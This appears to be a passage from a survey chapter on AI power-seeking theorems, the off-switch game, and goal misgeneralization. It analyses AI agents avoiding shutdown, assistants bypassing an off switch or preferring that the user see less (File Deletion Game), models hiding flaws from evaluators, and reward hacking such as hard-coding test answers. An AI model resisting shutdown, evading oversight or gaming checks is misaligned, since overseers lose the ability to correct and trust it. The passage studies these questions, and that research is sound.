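In these theorems, "seeking" power describes where an agent's choices lead, not what it wants. Turner and Tadepalli say that a trained policy seeks power when its actions lead to states with high POWER. A traveller who picks her next destination by sticking a pin in a world map will probably need a passport, even if she has no particular interest in going abroad. Likewise, an agent that picks an outcome at random will tend to stay alive, because most outcomes require survival.

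This agent still has to be competent. Turner and Tadepalli point out that driving to a randomly chosen destination is very different from turning the steering wheel at random. A Pac-Man player who pressed buttons at random would probably soon be caught by a ghost. The theorem no longer assumes that the agent chooses the best outcome, but applying it to outcomes assumes that the agent can bring about the outcome it chooses.

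For an agent with limited abilities, we should therefore count only the outcomes it knows how to reach. In the earlier environment with two end states on the left and three on the right, the agent can't find two of the three on the right. If it picks the best end state it can find, the theorem implies that it goes left for at least twice as many permutations as it goes right. Counting all five end states would instead suggest that it goes right for more permutations.

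### Leaving the first room

Turner and Tadepalli apply their result to *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game with very sparse rewards. The agent explores a temple full of traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. It has five actions: up, down, left, right and jump. At the start, the down action makes it climb down a ladder.

Suppose that every action except climbing down would kill the agent. A procedure that is retargetable over actions, like the bandit learner, tends to choose one of the other four actions and die. One that is retargetable over outcomes tends to climb down, because most later outcomes require survival. The theorem applies in both cases but gives opposite predictions, so we need to know whether changing the reward redirects the agent toward different actions or different outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over actions less worrying but less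 useful in practice.

Turner and Tadepalli then ask whether an agent will leave the first room. They begin with a planner that can reach any possible screen and picks the one with the highest reward at step 1,000. The planner can reach most of these screens only by leaving, since there are other rooms to see and more combinations of items and points. If 1,000 screens were possible without leaving and a million only by leaving, at least 1,000 times as many reward functions in each orbit would favour leaving as staying. They don't count the actual screens. If an agent leaves, comes back and finishes on a screen it could have reached by staying, they count that as staying, so their result can only understate how often agents leave.

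It is more realistic for the designer to choose just four numbers, the rewards for holding each kind of item at the end, than to write a separate reward for every screen. An agent that stays in the first room can finish with a key or with nothing. An agent that leaves can finish with only a sword, only a torch or only an amulet. If all four rewards are positive, swapping the key's reward with each of the other three gives a ratio of at least three to one in favour of leaving.

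The planner finds the best screen by exhaustive search, which no real agent could do. Learning algorithms have to discover the items by exploring, and some can't. DQN (deep Q-network), which combines Q-learning with a neural network, scored zero in this game in published experiments. Turner and Tadepalli infer that it never picked up even the first key. Its rewards would therefore have been 0 whatever values the designer had assigned to the four items, so changing those values can't affect what DQN learns or get it out of the room.

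Now suppose an algorithm can explore three more rooms and find a sword. Turner and Tadepalli argue that if the algorithm trains an agent to stay in the first room, the key must be worth more than the sword. Swapping their rewards would then make the agent leave to get the sword. An optimal agent would leave even without the swap, since it could finish with both items, which are worth more than the key alone. The swap matters for a learner that sometimes takes only the key.

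Go-Explore, an algorithm that did solve the game, is good at finding new places and remembering how to return to them. Turner and Tadepalli expect it to be even more retargetable, because it can discover more of the possible combinations of items. They didn't train Go-Explore or DQN with different item rewards to test this.

### Whether better training makes agents seek power

Turner and Tadepalli generalize from these examples, claiming that better training methods tend to be more retargetable. A useful method should be able to train an agent for many tasks, not just cleaning rooms. If the only reward in *Montezuma's Revenge* is for remaining in the starting state, any reasonable method will train the agent to stay there. If we move that reward to the end of the game, a weak method will fail to get the agent out of the first room, while a strong one will train it to finish the game.

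"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power" (2022) says that agents at the time posed no danger of seeking real-world power because they could not learn the long sequences of actions needed to stay switched on against their designers' wishes. The paper suggests that once training methods can teach such sequences, changing the reward could lead an agent to use them.

The steps of this argument have very different levels of support:

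| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| Procedures that depend only on expected utility favour the larger set | proof |
| So does the bandit learner | proof, given enough exploration |
| The planner tends to leave the first room | proof, assuming that most screens require leaving |
| Changing the item rewards can't get DQN out of the room | inference from published scores |
| Changing them can redirect a learner that explores four rooms | informal argument |
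| Go-Explore is highly retargetable | expectation, without a test |
| Better methods are more retargetable in general | speculation |
| Advanced training will produce agents that seek power in the real world | speculation |

The claim about better training methods is plausible if "better" means able to train agents for more tasks. But a method that can train an agent to reach almost any outcome can also train it to shut down when asked. Greater retargetability gives developers more control over the result, which depends on the rewards they choose.

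The theorem partly accounts for this by requiring that inputs be allowed. If Pac-Man's designers would only consider utilities that rank death first, every swap would produce an input outside the allowed set, and the procedure would no longer be retargetable from death to survival. But the theorem still counts all allowed inputs equally.

Thorstad says that most later power-seeking theorems, including one about the goals that agents learn in training, build on Turner and colleagues' model, and he expects many of his objections to apply to them too. His objection to counting permutations does apply to Turner and Tadepalli's theorem. He also objects that showing power would help with many goals doesn't show that agents will pursue it. Turner and Tadepalli partly answer this objection, because their theorem concerns what a procedure chooses, not just what would serve its goals.

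### From many settings to one agent

Retargetability is a property of a training procedure and does not determine whether a particular agent it produces seeks power. A developer who trains one agent with one reward function uses only one input from the orbit, so even if the procedure is 999-retargetable, that agent may be an exception that does not seek power.

Most inputs can also favour survival while most of the resulting agents die. Suppose a training procedure's agents all die when death has the highest utility, and 51% of them survive in each of the other four arrangements. The procedure is 2-retargetable because both swaps turn a preference for death into a preference for survival. But if developers trained equally many agents in each arrangement, only 34% would survive.

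A stronger condition would rule this out by requiring each swap to give survival at least as large a lead as death had before. Procedures that depend only on expected utility satisfy this condition in the Pac-Man example, but nobody has shown that the training of large neural networks does.

Comparisons of this kind can also go round in a circle, as in majority voting. Suppose a procedure has three possible settings and chooses among three places with these probabilities:

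| Setting | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |

It favours X over Y in two of the three settings, Y over Z in two, and Z over X in two. So we can't always use "most settings favour" to rank three or more sets of options by how strongly agents tend towards them.

The theorem about expected utility still needs exact symmetries, and having more options isn't enough. Suppose going right instead lets Pac-Man choose between two gambles, a 70% chance of the cherry and a 30% chance of the apple, or the reverse. He has two options on the right and only one on the left, but neither gamble is a copy of certain death. If the three outcomes have utilities 10, 9 and 0 in some order, dying is best whenever death is worth 10 or 9, because the better gamble is then worth at most 7. This happens in four of the six possible orders.

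Another gap concerns training that stops early. Many methods would produce an optimal policy if they ran forever, and optimal policies tend to seek power in the environments that the earlier theorems cover. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that, under mild conditions, this tendency already appears after some finite time, but they don't prove it or estimate how long it would take. The conditions would have to deal with ties. Suppose a procedure chooses death with probability $0.5 + 1/t$ after $t$ steps in every arrangement. It is indifferent in the limit, which is consistent with the theorem, but it favours death in every arrangement after any finite number of steps above two.

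Partial observability is also still a problem. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, Turner and Tadepalli assign rewards to what appears on the screen, so they can swap those rewards even if the screen doesn't show the game's full state. But many goals concern things an agent can't directly observe. Turner and Tadepalli write that they don't see how to apply their theorem to POMDPs with infinitely many states, and belief MDPs pose the same difficulty.

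## How partial observability changes incentives to avoid shutdown

Retargetability arguments do not require the agent to be optimal. To isolate the effect of partial observability, we can instead keep the agent optimal but let it observe only part of the state. The effect on its incentive to avoid shutdown depends on what its goal is about and, if a human holds the off switch, on what the human can see.

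### Goals about observations

Turner applied the power-seeking theorems to an agent that sees only part of the state by defining the agent's goal in terms of what it observes. An observation history is everything the agent observes from the first step to the last. If the numbers of steps, actions and possible observations are finite, there are finitely many histories, and a utility function can give each one any value. Each plan leads to a probability distribution over histories, and an optimal agent picks the plan with the highest expected utility. The swapping argument still works because it doesn't depend on which hidden states produced the observations.

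In Turner's example, an agent watches a black-and-white picture of $N$ pixels through a webcam and flips one pixel on each of $T$ steps. If it flips pixel 1 on the first step, it "dies", and its later actions have no effect on the picture. If it flips pixel 2 instead, it can keep flipping pixels.

Death leaves only one possible history. After flipping pixel 2, the agent has $N$ choices on each of the remaining $T-1$ steps. Each sequence of choices produces a different sequence of pictures, so the agent can bring about $N^{T-1}$ histories. With 10,000 pixels and 50 steps, that is $10{,}000^{49} = 10^{196}$ histories. We can swap the utility of the death history with that of any of these histories, so in each orbit at least $10^{196}$ times as many utility functions favour flipping pixel 2 as favour death.

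Chess programs show a similar effect in a fully observable game. A program that scores positions at random still plays better the further it looks ahead, which is known as the Beal effect. Moves that leave more options lead to more positions, so they are more likely to lead to the one with the best score. The program plays better because having more options happens to be useful in chess.

The tendency to survive is much weaker if the goal is a reward for each picture, as in an MDP. Suppose the last picture stays on the screen for ever and the agent maximises its average reward, so that only the last picture matters. A picture with four pixels can take 16 forms, but a living agent can end on only eight of them, because every step flips exactly one pixel and so changes whether the number of black pixels is odd or even. Turner wrongly counts all 16 as possible endings. Death leaves one ending,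 so if the rewards all differ, flipping pixel 2 is better in eight ninths of the orbit.

The tendency disappears if utility can depend on the agent's actions as well as its observations. A dead agent can still choose which pixel to try to flip, even though nothing happens, and each series of choices now counts as a separate history. This makes the number of histories after death equal to the number after survival. Swapping each death history with a survival history turns every utility function that favours death into one that favours survival, and vice versa, so each orbit contains equal numbers of both.

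With four pixels and 50 steps, the numbers are:

| Utility can depend on | Outcomes after death | Outcomes after flipping pixel 2 | Share of an orbit that favours pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the last picture | 1 | 8 | 8/9 |
| every picture | 1 | about $3 \times 10^{29}$ | nearly all |
| every picture and every action | about $3 \times 10^{29}$ | about $3 \times 10^{29}$ | 1/2 |

The agent has the same abilities in every row, and only the number of outcomes its goal distinguishes changes. Displaying a log of the agent's past actions on the screen would not change what the agent can do to the pixels, but it would remove the tendency to survive, because goals about the screen could then depend on those actions.

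We therefore can't say how strong the tendency is in a real agent without knowing what its goals are about, the same difficulty that Dreamland raised. The even split probably understates the tendency, because few developers would train an agent to prefer one useless series of button presses to another. Few goals depend arbitrarily on all 50 pictures, though, so a ratio like $10^{196}$ greatly overstates it.

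Partial observability can itself create a tendency to avoid shutdown. Suppose everything an agent does leaves a physical trace, so that each sequence of actions leads to a different complete state of the world. If the agent's goal can depend on the complete state, there are as many possible outcomes after shutdown as after survival, and each orbit (the set of goals produced by permuting the outcomes of one goal) contains as many goals that favor shutdown as favor survival. If the goal depends only on what a webcam shows, all the outcomes after shutdown look the same, while an agent that stays on can produce many different images.

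These counts assume that the agent can predict what it will observe after each action. As with the earlier theorems, randomness can break the symmetry. This happens if flipping pixel 1 makes a light flash one of two colours at random and flipping pixel 2 makes it flash one of three. The symmetry remains if the light flashes one of the same two colours at random whatever the agent does.

Turner has since judged this extension technically correct but irrelevant in practice, because it treats reward functions as goals and assumes optimal policies.

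### When information serves many goals

When an agent's goals depend on the hidden state rather than on its observations, partial observability can make survival less useful. Suppose an agent can switch itself off or go through one of two unmarked doors. One door leads to X and the other to Y, and each door is equally likely to be the one that leads to X. The utilities of X, Y and being off are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

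An agent that knows where the doors lead can choose the better of X and Y, which is worth 2/3 on average. Two thirds of the time, it prefers this to switching off. An agent that doesn't know gets an even gamble between X and Y whichever door it picks. The gamble is worth 1/2 on average, the same as being off, and the agent prefers the gamble only half the time. Reading a sign on the doors would therefore increase the agent's power as much as moving from Off to R1 would in the eight-state environment.

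Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, sets out a theorem of I. J. Good's that explains why so many goals favour gathering information. Suppose an agent will learn which of several possible facts $E$ is true before it chooses an action $f$. Then

$$\sum_E p(E)\,\max_f \mathbb{E}[u(f)\mid E] \;\ge\; \max_f \mathbb{E}[u(f)].$$

The left-hand side is the value of learning first and then choosing, and the right-hand side is the value of choosing now. The agent can't expect to lose by learning, because it can ignore the new information and do what it would have done anyway.

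This holds for every utility function, whereas the power-seeking theorems cover only "most" of them. But information is strictly useful only if it might change the agent's choice, so an agent that likes X and Y equally gains nothing from the sign.

Good's theorem also has conditions, and real agents may not meet them:

- **Learning is free.** It must not use up reward or change the agent's options or goals. In the tiger problem, each listen costs 1, so the agent eventually stops listening.
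- **The agent maximises expected utility.** One that gives extra weight to the worst case may refuse information because it could be misleading.
- **The agent is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly.** Neth points out that exact updating is NP-hard, so real agents can at best approximate it. Any chance of updating wrongly makes it rational to refuse free information in some situations.

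### The off-switch game

An assistant may also be unsure what its user wants. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, use this uncertainty to give a robot a reason to leave its off switch working. The robot is considering an action worth $U$ to a human. It wants to maximise the human's utility but doesn't know $U$. It has three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing the off switch, which is worth $U$.
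- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The human, who knows $U$, then either allows the action or switches the robot off.

A rational human allows the action only if it does no harm, so waiting is worth $\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]$. This is at least the value of acting at once, $\mathbb{E}[U]$, or of switching off, $0$. If the robot thinks that $U$ might be positive or negative, waiting is strictly better than both.

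Neth illustrates this with an example from Stuart Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking immediately is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, Alice agrees 60% of the time, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth $0.6 \times 30 = 18$.

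The result depends on Alice's answer reliably reflecting what she wants. If she pressed the switch at random, waiting would never be better than the best of the other two options. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. If the robot is certain of $U$, it has nothing to learn from Alice, and waiting can only make the outcome worse if she makes a mistake.

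Neth shows that even a small error rate can matter. Suppose Rob is more confident and thinks that the booking is worth between −10 and 90. Booking at once is now worth 40, and asking is worth 40.5 if Alice always answers correctly. If her answer is wrong with probability $\epsilon$, because she misspeaks or Rob mishears, asking is worth

$$0.9(1-\epsilon)\times 45 \;-\; 0.1\,\epsilon \times 5 \;=\; 40.5 - 41\epsilon.$$

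| Rob's estimate of the booking's value | Book at once | Ask, if Alice never errs | Asking is better if the error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |

In these cases, asking means doing whatever Alice appears to say. If Rob could hear her answer and then decide for itself, asking could never make it worse off, by Good's theorem. But above an error rate of 1.2%, the more confident Rob would book the hotel even after hearing a refusal, so an agent can want information from a human without wanting to obey.

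Neth argues that this undermines the purpose of the game. Designers hoped that uncertainty would make agents defer without anyone having to specify human preferences correctly. But whether Rob defers depends on its initial beliefs about those preferences, and specifying those beliefs correctly may be just as hard as specifying the preferences.

### When the human cannot see everything

In the original off-switch game, the AI doesn't know the human's preferences, but the human knows everything that matters. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) lets each player know something the other doesn't. The human and the AI each receive an observation of a hidden state. The AI then acts, waits or switches itself off, and if it waits, the human decides whether to let it act or switch it off. Both receive the same payoff, and they follow the pair of policies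 with the highest average payoff.

In the File Deletion Game, a user wants an assistant to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only she knows which. The assistant has either legacy code, which works on 1.0, or modern code, which works on 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it gives these payoffs:

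| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Suppose the assistant always waits. The user doesn't know which code she is approving. On version 1.0, approval is worth $(3-5)/2 = -1$, so she refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth $(-1+5)/2 = 2$, so she approves. The average payoff is 1.

Now suppose the assistant runs legacy code at once and waits only when it has modern code. Running legacy code is worth $(3-1)/2 = 1$ on average. With modern code, the user approves on version 2.0 and refuses on version 1.0, which is worth 5/2. The average payoff is

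$$\frac{1}{2}\times 1 + \frac{1}{2}\times\frac{5}{2} = \frac{7}{4}.$$

No other pair of policies does as well. The optimal assistant therefore bypasses the off switch half the time, even though the user is rational and shares its goal. It sometimes runs legacy code on version 2.0, which the user would have prevented if she had known. If the assistant could tell her which code it had, it could always wait, and she would approve only the two combinations that work, for an average payoff of 2.

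The assistant's goals in this game don't include survival, and avoiding shutdown gives it no future options. It acts without waiting for the user because, if it always waited, the user would have to decide without knowing which code the assistant has.

Garber and colleagues prove that the problem disappears if one side's observations are redundant, meaning they add no information about the state beyond what the other side observes. If the AI's observations are redundant, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the AI always waits. This result covers the original off-switch game and also cases where neither side knows the full state. If the human's observations are redundant, there is an optimal pair in which the AI never waits.

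### Why better information can reduce deference

One might expect an AI to defer more as the human learns more. That need not happen between the two extremes. In another version of the game, the operating system is 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is of type A or type B. All six combinations are equally likely:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

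If the user can see only the first digit of the version number, the assistant's best policy is to always wait for her approval. She approves if the version is 2.0 and refuses otherwise, for an average payoff of 1. If she can see the whole number, the assistant's best policy is to run type A code immediately and wait only with type B, which she approves if the version is 1.1 or 2.0. The code then runs in every case except the one with a payoff of -5, and the average payoff rises to 4/3, compared with 7/6 if the assistant always waited.

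Hiding information from the AI can also reduce deference. In another example from the paper, an assistant offers to fix all the bugs in a programmer's code, but it may introduce new ones. The programmer knows whether she is a novice or an expert, and the assistant sees how many bugs there are:

| | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Expert | −4 | −1 | 2 |

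An assistant that can tell whether there are few, some or many bugs waits in the first two cases and acts alone in the third. When it waits, a novice approves and an expert refuses, so they get every positive payoff and avoid every negative one, and the average payoff is 11/6. If the assistant can't distinguish "some" from "many", it does best to act alone in both cases and wait only when there are few. The average payoff then falls to 5/3, and the assistant waits in a third of cases instead of two thirds.

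More information for either side never lowers the best payoff the two can achieve in these games. It gives them new ways to decide when the action goes ahead, and the best of these may involve either more waiting or less.

If the AI can tell the human everything it observes, it can always wait for the human's decision without any loss. But Garber and colleagues show that a limited set of messages can make the AI wait less often than it would with no messages. Adding a short status report to an approval request therefore won't necessarily make an assistant ask more often.

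This happens partly because waiting gives the human information. In the File Deletion Game, a user who knows the assistant's policy can infer from a request for approval that the code is modern. Garber and colleagues also consider a human who ignores this clue and relies only on her own observation. They find that better information can still reduce deference, and that giving such a human more information can lower the payoff.

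Here is an example of the second effect, again with six equally likely combinations:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | −5 | −1 |
| Version 1.1 | −3 | 4 |
| Version 2.0 | 5 | 3 |

A user who sees only the first digit of the version number refuses the code on 1.0 and 1.1 and approves it on 2.0. The assistant's best policy is then to wait for her decision when the code is type A and to run it without asking when it is type B, which gives an average payoff of 11/6. A user who sees the whole number also approves the code on 1.1, because it has an average payoff of 0.5 there. She therefore no longer stops type A code on that version, and the best average payoff falls to 3/2. An assistant that wanted to maximise their shared payoff would therefore prefer her not to see the second digit.

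Garber and colleagues compare this with a finding by Emmons and colleagues that an AI helping a human may have an incentive to interfere with what the human observes. They also cite Lang and colleagues, who showed that training an AI on feedback from people who can't see all of its work can lead it to hide flaws. In all these cases, the problem comes from what the human can't see, even if the AI sees everything it needs.

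### How much the games assume

The games make several assumptions that matter for real assistants:

- **Shared payoffs.** The AI wants exactly what the human wants. An AI with a different goal could have further reasons to avoid shutdown.
- **A single round.** The AI never has to consider whether staying on would help it later, which is the main concern of the power-seeking theorems.
- **Free feedback.** In the hotel example, the more confident Rob gains only 0.5 by asking, so it would book at once if asking cost more than that.
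- **A rational human.** The main results assume that the human makes the best use of what she knows, including what the AI's waiting implies.

Both sides must also know the structure of the game. Even then, finding the best pair of policies is NP-hard, so real assistants and users may not find it. Garber and colleagues leave open how often situations like their examples arise in practice.

Garber and colleagues argue that an AI avoiding shutdown can be a problem even when this gives the human the highest payoff, because the payoff may not capture everything the human cares about. For example, a user might accept slower file deletion in return for a say in every decision, but the payoffs in the File Deletion Game don't include the value of that say.

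Other papers change the game's assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows for a human who may not always be rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) adds costly messages and a human with limited rationality. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead looks for utilities that would guarantee that an assistant accepts correction and shutdown, even when both sides have private information. It counts the off switch as functional only if an agent that waits and then receives an "off" reply enters a state it can't leave, which rules out an agent that only pretends to shut down.

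## What trained agents come to pursue

The robot in the off-switch game and all the agents in the power-seeking theorems have goals from the start, whereas real agents get whatever goals they have from training. High reward in training shows only that an agent's behaviour suited the situations it trained in, so an agent trained on a reward function may not end up with that function as its goal.

### What reward does to a network

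Turner, whose early theorems treat the reward function as the agent's goal, argued in 2022 that reward is not, in general, what a trained agent optimises. He had in mind policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network's parameters $w$ to make well-rewarded actions more likely. In the simplest version, an agent that takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then collects return $G$ changes its parameters by

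$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\, G\, \nabla_w \log \pi_w(a \mid s).$$

The last factor is the direction of parameter change that makes this action more likely in this state. The return and the learning rate $\eta$ set how far the parameters move. Suppose an agent in the bottom cell of the corridor is equally likely to go up or down, and a single parameter sets the odds. If it steps down and receives a reward of 1, a learning rate of 1 raises its chance of stepping down next time from 50% to about 62%. The network never receives the reward as an input, and the update doesn't require it to represent reward.

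Turner imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever in the network led to that result, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. Later the robot works out what the button does. It could press the button itself, but training has never strengthened a tendency to seek button presses. It may even have a reason not to, since pressing the button would train it to press buttons instead of clearing rubbish. Turner defines a "reward optimiser" as an agent that reliably prefers reward without the finished task to the finished task without reward.

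Training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the agent earns reward only by reaching one object, and that object is the only red thing around, training favours seeking red things as much as seeking reward. Evolution selected for reproductive success, but it did not produce people who care mainly about that. The convergence theorems for reinforcement learning don't show that trained agents will pursue reward either, because they assume that the agent keeps trying everything. If they applied to people, Turner points out, a rewarding enough drug would turn anyone into an addict.

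The argument's scope is disputed. According to a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern objects that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. This is plainly true of some, such as value iteration, which computes its policy directly from the reward function. Turner grants that an agent built to search for reward would maximise it.

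Turner has also conceded that language models are trained on a great deal of text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so they can produce a thought such as "this will score well" early on, which training can then strengthen. He now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce it spontaneously. He distinguishes it from reward hacking in the usual sense, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well, for example by writing the expected test answers into its code. A model can do that without pursuing the reward signal itself.

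### The coin and the right-hand wall

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations that an agent can learn a different goal from the one its reward describes. The best known uses CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives the only reward, worth 10. The agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 varied levels, all with the coin at the far right, next to a wall.

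Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged enemies and ran to the right-hand end, but it generally ignored the coin. They call this goal misgeneralisation, which means that the agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for something other than the intended goal. If the agent had got stuck or run into enemies, that would have been a failure of capability instead.

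The problem is hard to see in the agent's score. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in the same way in *CoinRun* and tested it on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a baseline that switched at random between three ways of moving right. The baseline did this well because the coin is often on the way, and the trained agent's small lead may come from avoiding monsters and traps. The problem was clearer in the trained agent's behaviour. In one level it missed the coin and then kept jumping against the right-hand wall, with the coin in view behind it.

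By another measure, the coin may have influenced the agent somewhat. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent would miss a coin it couldn't see, and their agent missed the real one somewhat less often than that.

Langosco and colleagues also tried to find out what the agent had learned to seek. Their training method uses an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates the return. The critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. They then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor ran through the wall and kept going right all 114 times it got there. The same rewards had trained both parts, but the critic had learned to value the wall and the actor had learned to go right, so it is hard to say which of these was "the agent's goal".

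Another of their experiments is closer to resource gathering. An agent in a maze received reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so the agent did best by collecting every key. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chests, although half of them were now useless. It had come to treat keys as worth having for their own sake. The extra keys brought no reward and took time to collect, though an observer could mistake this behavior for a strategy of accumulating resources.

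More varied training helps. Agents went for the coin far more often when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that placing coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. But the researchers in these experiments knew which correlation to remove, whereas in a complicated environment many things correlate with reward and nobody has a list of them.

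### Goals that training cannot tell apart

In the original CoinRun levels, an agent that wants the coin and an agent that wants to reach the right-hand end behave the same way. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, ask what this ambiguity implies about shutdown. They represent a goal as a reward for each state, and call a goal training-compatible if, in every state the agent visited in training, its action was the best one for that goal. The training-compatible goal set contains all such goals, which in CoinRun include getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end.

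Sometimes a little information is enough to choose between possible goals. Armstrong and colleagues' ACE algorithm used 50 levels with moved coins, without any rewards, and produced two candidates, getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end. A person could then pick the right one with a single bit of information. After further training on the chosen goal, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels.

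Krakovna and Kramar consider an agent that gets no such help. It is in a state it never visited in training, where one action is certain to shut it down and the others keep it running. Shutdown gives its reward only once, whereas Off in the eight-state environment gave its reward on every step. If the agent keeps running, some of the states it can reach are recurrent, meaning that some policy is certain to keep returning the agent to them. Let $V$ be the expected number of visits to a recurrent state, with later visits discounted. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, $V$ grows without limit, so it exceeds 1 for a patient enough agent.

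Suppose that shutting down is optimal. Then the shutdown reward $r_{\text{off}}$ must be at least as large as what the agent could collect from a recurrent state:

$$r_{\text{off}} \;\ge\; V\, r_{\text{rec}}.$$

If the two rewards are swapped, shutting down is worth only $r_{\text{rec}}$, while staying on is worth at least $V\, r_{\text{off}}$, which is more, so the agent avoids shutdown. The swap affects only states that the agent never visited in training, so Krakovna and Kramar conclude that the new goal is also training-compatible. If there are $n$ suitable recurrent states, the retargetability theorem then implies that the agent avoids shutdown under at least $n/(n+1)$ of the permuted goals, leaving ties aside.

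For example, suppose the agent can shut down or walk into one of four rooms and stay there. With $\gamma = 0.9$, staying in a room is worth ten times the room's reward. If the reward is 50 for shutting down and 4, 3, 2 and 1 for the rooms, shutting down is optimal, since the best room is worth only 40. These five rewards can be assigned to the five places in 120 ways, and shutdown is optimal only in the 24 that give it the 50. Avoiding shutdown is optimal for the other 80% of goals.

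That is a minimum. If the rewards were 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, no assignment would favour shutdown, because collecting 5 once is worth less than collecting 4 on every step.

Krakovna and Kramar list the assumptions they would like future work to relax:

- The agent learns a goal in training.
- Training picks this goal at random from the training-compatible set, with every goal equally likely.
- The environment has finitely many states and actions.
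- No reward is negative.
- The discount factor is high.
- The agent can't get from the new situation back to any state it visited in training.

The agent need not optimise the training reward, but in the new situation it still has to see the full state and follow the best policy for whatever goal it has learned. Everything that keeps real agents from optimising a given reward function could also keep them from optimising a learned one.

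The random draw seems the hardest assumption to accept, and CoinRun is evidence against it. Training puts no limit on rewards in levels the agent has never seen, so a goal drawn at random from the compatible set could put its highest reward anywhere in them. Agents with such goals would go to many different places, but Langosco and colleagues got consistent behaviour when they repeated the training from different random starting points. They expect agents to learn stand-ins for the intended goal that are simpler or come up more often. An agent with a simple habit of going right would run into an off switch in its path, unless the switch looked like one of the hazards it had learned to avoid.

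The proof also works only if the agent can't reach the new situation from the states it visited in training. Suppose a robot passes the same closed door every day in training, and the new situation lies behind it. If a swap put a very large reward there, the best action in training would have been to open the door. The robot's behaviour in training would no longer be optimal for the swapped goal, so that goal would not be training-compatible. The proof works for CoinRun, where the agent can't get from one level to another, but a robot in a warehouse or a program on the internet may be able to reach many states that it never tried in training.

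Thorstad objected that the earlier theorems ignore what designers do. Krakovna and Kramar partly answer this objection, since designers' choices restrict the set of goals in their model. But in that model, the designers' influence ends where the training data ends. The CoinRun agent kept going right on levels it had never seen, so training can shape behaviour beyond the training data too, for better or worse.

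### Ngo and Turner on optimal policies

In an online exchange about the power-seeking theorems, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo asked Turner why anyone should study the policies that would maximise training reward if agents don't pursue it.

Ngo thought that what a trained agent pursues depends on how it develops. A highly intelligent planner with no goals, if trained on a random reward function, would probably end up seeking things that are useful for most goals. A randomly initialised network trained on a random reward function would more likely get stuck early and never form anything like a goal. Networks might also be good at learning rules of conduct but bad at learning to plan, and so could score well without seeking power.

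Ngo argued that the optimal human, by the standard of reproductive success, would be born knowing an enormous amount, which tells us nothing about actual humans. He said that he knew almost nothing about the optimal way to play the video game StarCraft, but could still say confidently that AlphaStar, a program that plays it well, would not take over the world. He compared an optimal policy to a cheat sheet, which can look like skill in very simple cases but isn't skill.

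Turner replied that optimal behaviour is the easier case and a sensible place to begin, as physicists begin with simplified models. To connect this to real agents, he argued that if staying on serves most goals better, and people can see this, then a reasonably intelligent agent can see it too, even if it is far from optimal. He also pointed out that many training algorithms provably converge to an optimal policy. Ngo answered that almost none of these proofs cover neural networks.

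Turner later added a note to the exchange, writing that Ngo had been "very right" and that his own failure to listen to Ngo had made his work much less useful. He still thinks the theorems are interesting, but as results about an internal utility function that an agent applies to the outcomes it represents when it plans, not about optimal policies for a reward function.

This seems the better reading, and it fits the retargetability theorem, which requires a decision procedure that can be directed at different outcomes but doesn't require that procedure to be optimal. It also means the theorems apply only to agents with something like an internal planner that scores outcomes. Turner's bridge has the same requirement, because an agent can notice that staying on serves its goals only if it already has goals that staying on would serve.

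### Models that reason about their graders

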